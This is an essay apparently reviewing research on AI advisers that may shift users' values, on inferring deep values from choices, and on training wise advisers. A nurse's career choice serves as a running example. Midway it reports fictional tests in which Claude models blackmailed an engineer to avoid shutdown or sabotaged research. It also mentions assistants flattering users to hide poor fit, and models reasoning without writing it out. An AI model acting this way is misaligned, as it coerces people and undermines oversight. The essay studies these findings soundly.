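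One could require that the person approve of a nudge both before and after their values change. That would protect the reluctant parent, but Pettigrew describes a case where it fails. Before deciding, someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they adopt, they will value life as a parent at 12 and life without children at 8. They prefer parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adopting meets the requirement. Yet it takes them from a life they would have valued at 120 to one they value at 12. Pettigrew thinks they would do better to stay childless and live with a slight regret.

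### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think it is a mistake to aim for no influence on people's preferences, because such influence is natural and unavoidable. They also think that following Carroll and colleagues' safest definition would often mean doing nothing. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, borrows from control theory, the engineering study of how to steer systems that change over time. It aims to keep changes in a person's preferences within acceptable limits.

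They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. At the end of a night shift, the nurse may want to sleep, aim to earn more, see themselves as someone who looks after patients, and value kindness and security. These layers can conflict, they change over time, and interaction helps form them.

The model follows five things at each time t: the state of the world (x), the person's preferences (θ), their beliefs about the world (b), the system's action (a) and the design of the interaction (m). The next state of the world, preferences and beliefs depend, with some randomness, on all five:

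(x, θ, b) at t + 1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at t)

Designers choose m, which might include whether a careers app shows salaries first. Separating m from a, the app's learned behaviour, helps to show which of them is changing what people want. Within five constraints, the system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, though it can only estimate that well-being.

The constraint of inner coherence limits conflict between the layers. If D measures how far they recommend incompatible actions, the total over time has to stay below a tolerance ε:

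Σ γᵗ D(θ at t, situation at t) ≤ ε

The factor γ can give later conflicts less weight. In Kanwal and Tran's example, someone who works extra to support their family, but undermines their family life by doing so, may need to revise the goal of earning more. However, the formula counts only the conflict, so a system could satisfy it just as well by persuading that person to care less about their family.

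Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back from the end of the period, would not clearly prefer another readily available course. Because the person judges only at the end, this endorsement, like later approval, may itself result from the system's influence. In the ten-round example, the influenced person would endorse everything. Kanwal and Tran suggest that endorsement over a longer window could replace a single final verdict. This would detect a brief enthusiasm but not a lasting change produced by the system.

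Much therefore depends on the constraint of bounded influence. It compares the person's expected preferences at each moment with what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. It limits both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. In the ten-round example, the value of A falls by 1 and the value of B rises by 2. These changes add up to a gap of 3, which lasts nine rounds and totals 27. A limit of 2 at any moment, or of 20 in total, would rule out the influence.

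Kanwal and Tran say the limit at each moment restricts the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap, so it would also rule out a slow change that ended in the same place. A more serious problem is that a limit on size treats good and bad changes alike. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

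Epistemic integrity is easier to defend. It requires that factual errors affecting what the person wants not be expected to grow. Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about their education can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. Telling the nurse that managers lose overtime pay might also change what the nurse wants, but few people would call that manipulation. By design, the constraint does not cover moral disagreements.

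The remaining constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, applies when the system is unsure of someone's preferences or when those preferences are unstable. The system should then favour actions that keep the person's options open, including their ability to change their mind. For the nurse, a six-month secondment would be better than resigning from the ward.

Constructive Alignment is a preliminary proposal with no experiments to support it. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the layers, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they acknowledge that these choices are partly moral. They also suggest that the requirements should increase with a system's influence, so a tool that plans the nurse's route to work would have to meet few of them.

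### When an adviser holds people to their past

An adviser can also do harm by protecting a person's old values too firmly. It might keep protecting the nurse's free evenings after the children have left home, because it learned the nurse's priorities when they were small. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of the AI company Google DeepMind studied this risk by simulating a whole population.

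They usually simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, over 10,000 steps. Each person's values were a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions shared by everyone and 20 specific to a group. Another point represented the values best suited to current social conditions, and it drifted by 0.002 per step. At each step, people's values moved a little at random, and also towards their neighbours' values, the best-suited values, and their assistant's estimate of their values. This estimate was a running average of the person's past values, so it was always somewhat out of date. People gained more utility the closer their own values and their assistant's estimate were to the best-suited values.

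The more strongly the assistants pulled people towards their past values, the lower the population's final utility. For one person with one assistant, Tomašev and colleagues derived how far the person eventually falls behind a steady drift:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) × speed of drift

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture, and w is how quickly the person learns from their surroundings. With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 times the distance that conditions move in one step. It would be 20 times that distance without any pull, and 120 times with α = 0.5. Raising λ to 0.5 at the default pull reduces the lag to 24 times that distance, which removes most of the lag that the pull adds.

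Sudden changes had a similar effect. After a shock of size 0.8, populations with stronger pulls took longer to regain 90 per cent of their earlier utility, and recovery was slowest where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a shorter run with a shock of 1.5, people with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

Perhaps the most worrying result is that people keep using the assistant. In the model, they stop when its picture of them no longer fits. But under a steady drift, the gap between a person and that picture depends only on the speed of the drift and on λ, so a stronger pull holds people further back without making the assistant seem less accurate to them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and show that it is harder to escape when the assistant hides the mismatch by flattering people.

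The finding about utility is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model defines utility as fitting current conditions. Anything that slows people's adaptation therefore counts as harmful. If the nurse's hospital came to admire only rank and pay, the nurse would score best by admiring them too. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that attachment to past values could protect people if, for instance, support for human rights were eroding. They propose that an assistant reduce its influence when someone's values no longer suit their surroundings, but the assistant would need to know which values would suit them. The simulation gives more support for updating an assistant's picture of the nurse's values than for encouraging the nurse to adapt.

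### Deciding on behalf of a future self

Philosophers have asked how people should make such choices for themselves, and their answers imply different roles for an adviser. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change what people value and also teach them what the experience is like, which they could not have known beforehand. Becoming a parent is the standard example. People facing such a choice therefore can't compare the options by imagining how much they would value each. Paul suggests they can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

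On this view, an adviser should not tell the nurse how fulfilling management would be. The adviser might reply that it has records of thousands of nurses who made the move. Paul answers that people who make such a decision based on statistics about others, against their own sense of what they want, are not choosing authentically. Pettigrew is less troubled by statistical evidence. He argues that we can predict from other people's behaviour that someone will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain without denying that they choose freely. He seems right that the evidence is compatible with freedom. The nurse can also learn from it that the job tends to change people, but not whether to welcome the change.

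In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard puts less emphasis on the moment of decision and argues that people often acquire a value by working towards it over a long time. For example, a student might take a music class hoping to learn to love music that means little to them now. The student can't yet say fully why the music is worth loving, but expects to understand the reason better later. One of Pettigrew's examples fits this account well. Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, and expects that spending time with a certain friend would have that effect.

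If Giang asked an AI system for help with this, the system would influence Giang's values as part of Giang's own project. The person in the ten-round example, by contrast, never tried to become someone who values B. Callard's account explains this difference, which none of the scores in the example can measure. The account gives less guidance about changes that nobody aims at, and the nurse may not want to become someone who loves management. It also matters where an aspiration came from, because an adviser could suggest it and then offer to help with it.

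Pettigrew's own answer is to give weight to all of a person's selves. He thinks that someone making a decision chooses on behalf of their past, present and future selves, somewhat as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. Each self should get at least some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent, and the value of an outcome is the weighted average:

Value of an outcome = Σ weight of each self × how much that self values the outcome

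Suppose the present self gets three-quarters of the weight and the future self a quarter. If the parent ends up valuing parenthood at only 12, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for remaining childless. So the method avoids the mistake that approval before and after would make. Pettigrew's reluctant parent now values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would come to value parenthood at 128. Adopting is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for remaining childless. The method therefore permits the nudge that seemed plainly illegitimate, and Pettigrew endorses this result.

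This is a reasonable way for people to weigh changes they foresee, but it would be a risky objective for a system that can cause those changes. With the same weights, influence in the ten-round example is worth ¼ × 18 = 4.5, and leaving the person alone is worth 10. But if the assistant could make the person value B at 5 instead of 2, influence would be worth ¼ × 45 = 11.25, which is more than leaving the person alone. Giving the present self more weight only increases how much the assistant must make the future self value B before influence scores higher.

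Pettigrew also thinks that when people have not decided how much weight to give their future selves, others may steer them only towards what they would have chosen if they had thought about it. Without this safeguard, a government, or any other actor with great power over people's lives, could shape what those people want. An AI adviser that millions of people consult may well have such power. It would also have trouble applying the safeguard, since the nurse might give future selves different weights after different conversations. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

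An adviser can more safely raise the matter before the person's values change. It could tell the nurse that many managers stop missing bedside care within a year or two, and ask whether that is reassuring or a reason to refuse the job. Some nurses would be relieved, while others would not want to become someone who no longer missed their patients.

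## How can a system tell deep values from passing wants?

Before an adviser can warn the nurse that managers often stop missing bedside care, it has to learn that bedside care matters to the nurse. Its only evidence is the nurse's choices, ratings, requests and answers, all of which also reflect things other than the nurse's values.

### What an adviser can observe

Suppose the hospital's staffing app shows that the nurse accepted almost every extra shift last winter. The nurse may have wanted the money, felt unable to let a short-staffed ward down, or got used to pressing "accept". *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general problem with inferring values from preferences. A preference can come from impulse, social pressure or addiction as easily as from a value. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether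 they are ambitious or under pressure from others.

Ratings and requests have the same problem. The nurse might rate a reply highly because it was useful or because it was flattering. "Help me maximise my income" might express a long-standing aim or a passing mood after a large bill.

Economists have tried to correct for distortions in preferences, for instance by ignoring choices people make while addicted or adjusting for missing information. But someone still has to decide which circumstances distort a choice and how much information is enough, as Edelman and colleagues point out, and that can't be determined from the choices alone.

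The adviser could instead ask the nurse to pick between a paid shift and an evening at home. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) explain why such forced choices can mislead. They study people deciding how an automated system should behave, and model each person as having several priorities that may not combine into a single ranking.

Some priorities are about a whole pattern of decisions. For example, a person may want a system not to harm protected groups disproportionately, which nobody can check by looking at one decision. The nurse may not mind missing any particular evening but mind very much missing most of them. If asked about one evening at a time, the nurse might choose the shift every time. Flanigan and Si show that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from answers about single decisions, so asking more questions of the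 same form would not help.

Other priorities do apply to single cases but conflict with each other, and someone torn between them may answer arbitrarily if forced to choose. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. This worked even when people didn't indicate whether they were torn or didn't care. An adviser should therefore accept "I can't say" as an answer, which may also help it learn faster.

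### Rankings, plain text and thick models

Even perfectly consistent preferences can fit several values. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic taught one copy of a small language model that a set of cheese preferences came from valuing affordability, and taught another copy that they came from valuing American things. They then trained both copies on those same preferences. Each copy went on to apply the value it had been taught to other subjects, such as art and transport. No one could have told from the cheese preferences alone which value was the right one.

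Edelman and colleagues compare three ways of representing what people value. In the table, the nurse's entries are illustrations.

| | Preference model | Values as text | Thick model of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | A ranking of options, or a utility function | Principles or wishes in ordinary language | Values in a set structure, with their reasons and their relations to one another |
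| What it might record about the nurse | Ranks the management post above the ward post | "Family comes first" | What the nurse looks for in time with the children, why it matters, and when it outweighs other things |
| Main weakness | Mixes values with other motives and omits reasons | Open to many readings, and to slogans | Mostly theoretical, with few working examples |

Text can at least include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues object that it leaves too much to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a chatbot instructed to "be helpful to users" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They argue that asking a follow-up question only postpones the difficulty, because the chatbot has no standard for what an adequate account of someone's values would include. That seems too strong, since a follow-up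 question can rule out some readings. If the nurse says "family comes first", the adviser can ask whether that means more money for the family or more time with them.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, provide some indirect evidence that descriptions of values omit a lot. They trained language models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' adherence to 66 values. Similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how training on one changed adherence to the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activity while applying the two values predicted this better (0.45), and examples of behaviour also predicted it much better than descriptions did. These results are about training models, not understanding people, but they suggest that an adviser should ask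 what the nurse does when putting family first.

A thick model of value restricts what can count as a value and records how values relate. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without dictating what anyone says. A designer might admit only things that are part of living well, which would exclude wealth because it is only a means. They might also require that a value come from situations people have faced, that it hold up from many points of view, or that it correct an omission in an earlier value.

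They acknowledge that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". Other researchers have done little to develop them further. Only 3 per cent of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues examined described values thickly, meaning in the social setting where people live by them.

### Values as what people pay attention to

The most developed example is in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). The paper builds on the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and hopes for one that allows an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

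They use the term "attentional policies" for the things a person attends to when making a choice. A policy is constitutive if the person considers attending to that thing part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. On this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person who values honesty looks for precise wording and for chances for the other person to speak. Another notices whether their words match their inner sense of what is true, even when speaking up feels risky.

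People rarely describe their values like this unprompted, so Klingefjord and colleagues built an interviewer using GPT-4. Each participant chose one of three difficult messages to a chatbot. The senders were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone asking which weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6th. The interviewer then asked the participant what the chatbot should consider when replying.

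If someone answered with a rule or slogan, the interviewer could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask what the person attended to in similar choices, when they had lived by the value, or what someone they admired would notice. It then checked that these things mattered in themselves and drafted a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of policies. The participant could edit the card until satisfied.

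If the nurse said "family comes first", such an interviewer might ask for a time when the nurse had lived by that. The nurse might remember an evening when one of the children said nothing for an hour and then explained why they hated school. The card might then list "signs that a child is working up to saying something" and "whether I am unhurried enough to hear it". These details are more useful to an adviser than a target number of evenings, because they suggest that an evening at home after a 12-hour shift may be worth little.

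### The moral graph

Cards alone don't show which value to follow when several apply, so Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants to judge which of two values was wiser in a given context. A person considers value A wiser than value B if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B in that context. A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance B with something else that matters.

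To make the judgement easier, GPT-4 wrote a story about someone who moved from one value to the other. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting network is the moral graph.

They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. Suppose that, for the homework question, participants judge "understand the child" wiser than "keep firm rules", and "share the child's curiosity" wiser than "understand the child". The last two values have one arrow each pointing to them, so a simple count would tie them. PageRank gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that itself ranks highly. In its usual form:

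score of a value = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ (score of each value pointing to it ÷ number of arrows leaving that value)

Firm rules scores 0.15, understanding scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.28, and curiosity scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.39. Curiosity scores highest although nobody compared it directly with firm rules. This ranking assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from one comparison to the next, and Klingefjord and colleagues have evidence of that for only a single step.

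Their trial involved 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded it, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. The typical participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle of judgements. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented. When the researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair.

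The trial also provided some evidence, from one value in one scenario, that the method can pick out relevant experience. Among people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

Participants were just as likely to approve values from other scenarios (38.3 per cent of those they saw) as values from their own (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards apply widely. It could also mean that people paid little attention to context, which would be a problem for a method that relies on it.

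The main weakness is that the researchers had GPT-4 write stories that made each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed partly because the stories were convincing. The researchers recognise this risk and suggest replacing the stories with real changes from people's conversations. Participants' satisfaction shows that they accepted the process, but it doesn't show that the winning values were wise.

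A graph of what 500 Americans think wise would not show the nurse's values either. The same structure could in principle record one person's learning, for example that the nurse once tried to be home every evening and later came to care more about being unhurried. The trial did not test this.

In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger graph, but the moral graph does not seem to have been used much since. *Full-Stack Alignment* uses the original trial as its case study, and lists among its open questions whether the method would work for larger and more diverse populations.

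OpenAI has since tried a simpler way of asking for reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot replies, then rate criteria for a good reply from −10 to +10. Participants could also add their own criteria. The researchers combined the ratings into scores and tested them on new replies. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of comparisons. Criteria pooled from many people therefore predict the crowd's preferences better than an individual's, but the nurse's adviser has to understand one person.

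### The Deep Value Benchmark

Interviews take time, and many systems will instead guess what people value from their past choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that do this learn the values behind the choices or only their surface features. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of these doctors happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that mistook this for a preference for family medicine would recommend family doctors and ignore specialists who explain things well.

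The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. The model first sees examples in which a user always chooses an AI tool with one deep value and one surface feature over a tool with a different pair. For instance, the user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally, so either the value or the style could explain every choice. The test question then swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user would pick the informal tool that avoids harm or the formal one that promotes justice.

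The score is the deep value generalisation rate:

rate = predictions that follow the deep value ÷ all predictions

A model that always followed the value would score 1, one that always followed the surface feature would score 0, and guessing would score 0.5.

Ashkinaze and colleagues took the deep values from two established lists. Six, including justice and keeping faith, come from the duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross. Five, including tradition and benevolence, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. For the surface features, GPT-4o suggested pairs of opposites, and the researchers kept the 20 pairs that best met three conditions: human raters saw them as shallow, as having no clearly better side, and as relevant in many settings. The choices covered eight areas of life, such as healthcare, finance and education. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 examples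 before each test question.

The average rate was 0.30 across nine models and 104,725 answers, and every model scored below chance. The researchers also asked models to reason step by step and told them explicitly to follow the deep value.

| Model, from highest to lowest standard score | Standard prompt | Told to follow the deep value | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
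| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, and the smaller model did better in three of five comparisons within a model family. Extra examples made almost no difference. Reasoning lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because the models focused on the surface features in their explanations. Scores depended more on which value was tested. Models followed tradition about half the time (0.51) and universalism, concern for everyone's welfare, fairly often (0.42), but they did worst with keeping faith and self-improvement.

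A model that predicts from style gets a low rate, but it hasn't contradicted any evidence, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. The benchmark also makes the model choose A or B, when a good adviser would ask the user which feature mattered. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the perfect match between style and values in the examples is a worst case, and that values do not always guide choices. They suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores.

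The explicit instruction removed the ambiguity about what to predict, yet the average rose only to 0.33. Models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so the difficulty seems to be inferring the value from the choices. People may find that hard too. Human participants predicted the value-based choice 91 per cent of the time, but the researchers had already told them which value the user preferred.

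All nine models are now old, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. The closest recent evidence is *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict which reply a particular user would prefer. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than 76 per cent in any subject area, and some larger models again did worse than smaller ones from the same family. But this test doesn't separate values from surface features, so it can't show whether newer models still have the weakness that Ashkinaze and colleagues found.

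### Does "deep" already assume a theory of value?

Sorting deep wants from shallow ones requires some idea of what makes a want deep. Ashkinaze and colleagues rely on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people want from what they want to want. Klingefjord and colleagues rely on Taylor. A critic could say that these systems apply a philosopher's view of values rather than discover people's own.

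Edelman and colleagues answer that any system has to take a view about what might matter, because it must choose among endlessly many comparisons to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a system has to ask about keeping promises under pressure, or about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder. Whoever writes those questions already has a concept of integrity. A thick model at least makes that view explicit, so that people can challenge it.

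This is a good reply to anyone who thinks preferences are neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular theory is right. The moral graph's definition of a value may well leave out things people care deeply about. Edelman and colleagues report that some participants who began with what the Bible says about abortion ended up attending to whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. A devout participant might reply that the authority of scripture was the value, and that the interviewer had replaced it with something milder. It is somewhat reassuring that people in the trial who began with ideological statements felt just as well represented as everyone else.

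The benchmark has a similar problem with individuals. Its raters saw the deep values as deeper on average, but the original set of surface features averaged only 0.34 on a scale from −2 (deep) to +2 (shallow). One of those features was whether an AI system uses formal titles. Most people may not care, but a patient who has often been talked down to by doctors could see a formal title as a matter of respect. Even specialists find such categories hard to apply. Smart and colleagues' annotators agreed only 53 per cent of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin.

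An adviser can therefore use a theory to decide what to ask, but should let the nurse overrule it. If the nurse insists that a high salary matters for its own sake, perhaps because it proves to a doubtful family that nursing is a real profession, the adviser should not dismiss this because money is only a means in its theory. It also shouldn't ignore a want just because it is shallow, such as a nurse's wish to sleep at the end of a night shift.

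### Do people invent the values they report?

A more practical worry is that the nurse may not have had the value on the card until the interviewer asked about it. People often produce reasons for a choice after they have made it. The chatbot that shifted moral judgements in the experiment by Teng and colleagues was trying to push its 53 participants' strict judgements towards leniency and their lenient ones towards strictness. An interviewer is trying to listen, but it may still influence the answers because it chooses the questions and writes the first draft of the card. Edelman and colleagues warn that systems using plain text can mistake suggestions a user only accepted for the user's own values, and the same could happen with a values card.

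Klingefjord and colleagues think their cards are harder to make up than slogans, because people learn what to attend to by living by a value. Asking for a real episode probably helps, since the nurse would struggle to describe an unhurried evening without having had one. But people also tidy up their memories, and the trial did not compare the cards with how participants behaved. Participants said they had a clearer idea of what was important to them afterward, but we would expect this whether they had discovered their values or invented them.

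Invention is sometimes acceptable. The nurse's final definition of a good parent was also new, but it had held up when tested against a colleague's case. The more important tests are whether the nurse would still accept the card a month later, when someone else asked the question differently, and whether the card influences what the nurse does.

But the adviser can't simply trust behaviour over the card, because pressure and habit affect behaviour. Suppose the card describes unhurried evenings, but the nurse keeps accepting every extra shift. The nurse may have invented the value to please the interviewer, or may hold it sincerely but be unable to refuse the ward manager. These explanations call for different advice, so the adviser would do better to ask about the mismatch than to decide which is true.

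## How could a wise adviser be built?

An adviser has to notice the mismatch between the nurse's extra shifts and wish for unhurried evenings, decide that it is worth raising, and ask about it tactfully. Developers could try to produce these habits by training a model on good examples, instructing it to reflect, or adding a separate layer that examines each request. They could also write down how the model should treat people, or change what the finished product rewards. Most of these designs are still proposals. Experiments so far have mainly tested how a model behaves, which is easier to measure than how well it advises.

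### Learning from ratings or from wise people

Leong's essay *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* compares and rates four ways of training an adviser. The essay won a prize in the 2024 AI Impacts competition. Leong calls the ratings "hot-takes" and has no experiments to support them, but the reasons behind them are useful.

The direct approach is to train the model as companies already train chatbots, using written examples of good advice and people's ratings of its replies. Leong expects this to be powerful and easy to set up, which is partly why it is worrying. Raters would have to judge whether a reply is wise as soon as they read it, although people disagree about what wisdom is and may need years to find out whether a decision was wise. If the nurse's wording hinted that they wanted the management post, a model could get a high rating just by agreeing.

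Ratings can also hide misunderstandings. In Leong's example, Adam rates a piece of advice as wise because he reads it sensibly, but Bob reads it in another natural way that makes it very unwise. "Put your family first" could be misunderstood this way if the rater took it to mean spending time with family and the nurse took it to mean earning more for them.

Leong prefers imitation learning, in which developers train a separate model to imitate each of several people they consider wise. They would take a model trained on internet text and train it further on serious discussions, then on the person's own writing and conversation. The nurse could put the question to models of a retired ward sister, a hospital chief executive and a monk, and have them debate it.

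The main attraction is that developers can check the result. They can ask the ward sister whether she would have said what the model said, and they can hold back some of a dead philosopher's writing from training to see whether the model predicts it. Nobody can check as quickly whether advice is wise. Leong also thinks a model that learned to cheat would do less harm this way, because it would mislead people about what the ward sister would say rather than about what is true.

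Imitating individuals also keeps each person's advice intact. Warren Buffett may be a good guide to getting rich and the Dalai Lama to spiritual growth, but someone who followed half of each man's advice might achieve neither. A model trained on many people's ratings is likely to blend their views in this way. Leong is probably right about this danger, though people sometimes need a blend. The nurse might do best in a post that combined management with some clinical work, which neither the chief executive nor the ward sister would think to recommend.

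The check's weakness is that it measures how closely a model matches a person, not whether its advice is wise. A model could perfectly reproduce the ward sister's conviction that nobody should leave the bedside and still give advice that is wrong for this nurse. Someone also has to decide who counts as wise. Leong replies that the direct approach involves the same kind of choice, only hidden, and that different users can consult different people. Users may also trust the advisers less blindly when they can see them disagree. That seems a real benefit, but a nurse who badly wanted the new job could listen only to the chief executive.

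The other two approaches look less promising. Under the principled approach, researchers would work out the principles of wisdom and build an adviser on them. Leong thinks this would give the most coherent advice if anyone managed it, but doubts that even fifty years would be enough, and expects a partial answer to have large blind spots. Under the scattergun approach, a model would choose from a fixed stock of sayings and anecdotes, using past users' ratings to decide which to show. Because it couldn't write its own text, it couldn't manipulate anyone very much, but it also couldn't offer the nurse much more than a saying or anecdote.

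A coach could instead learn from how people's lives turned out. *Designing artificial wisdom: GitWise and AlphaWise* proposes training a system on biographical data to predict which ways of making decisions work best for people with particular traits in particular surroundings. But the system would learn what works for achieving certain goals, so someone must supply the goal before it can help. Biographies are also an unrepresentative sample, because few are written about ordinary lives, such as that of a nurse who turned down a promotion and was glad of it.

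### Teaching reasons as well as answers

All these approaches need a model to choose a suitable way of thinking, and ordinary training is a poor way to teach this because it scores the model's output. Johnson and colleagues, whose account of wisdom centres on metacognition, suggest two remedies. Developers could first train a model to recognise what a situation calls for, such as intellectual humility, and then train it to act on that well. Or they could train both skills together in the same examples. In the nurse's case, the model would learn to recognise a request from someone who may not have decided what they want, and to ask before advising.

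*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that teaching reasons helps. The paper comes from Anthropic, whose older Claude models had behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model with a goal learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

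The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI did nothing wrong, but this helped surprisingly little. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for behaving well, and misconduct fell much further. Finally, they tried examples in which the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the AI for advice.

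| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI behaves well in a similar dilemma | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model to advise other people therefore improved its own conduct as much as training it on near-copies of the test, using one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training on the near-copies had reduced misconduct in the test but had not made the model behave much better elsewhere.

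The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A Claude model drafted a reply for each example, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misconduct rose to 19 per cent. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or keeping calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers don't know whether that mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

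This is encouraging for building a wise adviser, but only indirectly. The experiments measured whether the model behaved well, not whether users received better advice. The training dilemmas also all included a tempting but wrong option. The nurse can take either job without breaking a norm, so a model that had learned to steer people away from cheating might have nothing useful to add. And because the researchers rewrote the replies to fit the constitution, the model was trained on Anthropic's standards, which can't include how much this nurse values bedside care.

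A later statement from the same company is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), whose team studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this improvement continues, developers will find it harder to tell whether the reasons a model gives are the ones it acts on.

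The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the test transferred poorly and training on advice transferred well. But their results don't show that a habit such as asking what the money is for would spread from one subject to another. A developer who trained that habit on questions about careers would have to test for it on questions about health, marriage and moving house.

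### Asking a model to reflect first

Instructions are much easier to change than training. On its research site, Meaning Labs, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes a prototype that uses a chain of prompts to make GPT-4 reflect before it answers. The institute says a wise AI has two essential features. It "struggles" with moral situations, which means it grasps what is at stake, learns from outcomes, and revises the policies that guide it. It also has reasons and values that people can recognise as good, and it can explain how they influenced a decision.

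The institute sometimes adds two more features. One is an understanding of what makes human activities such as science, leadership and love meaningful. The other is respect for what is great in human life, which would lead the system to support what each user finds meaningful instead of trying to keep them engaged.

Before replying, the prototype identifies the moral considerations in the situation, checks whether its current policies address them, and updates the policies if they don't. Suppose its policy was to answer career questions by comparing pay. It might detect that the nurse had mentioned two children, find that the policy didn't account for them, and adopt a new policy of asking who else the decision affects.

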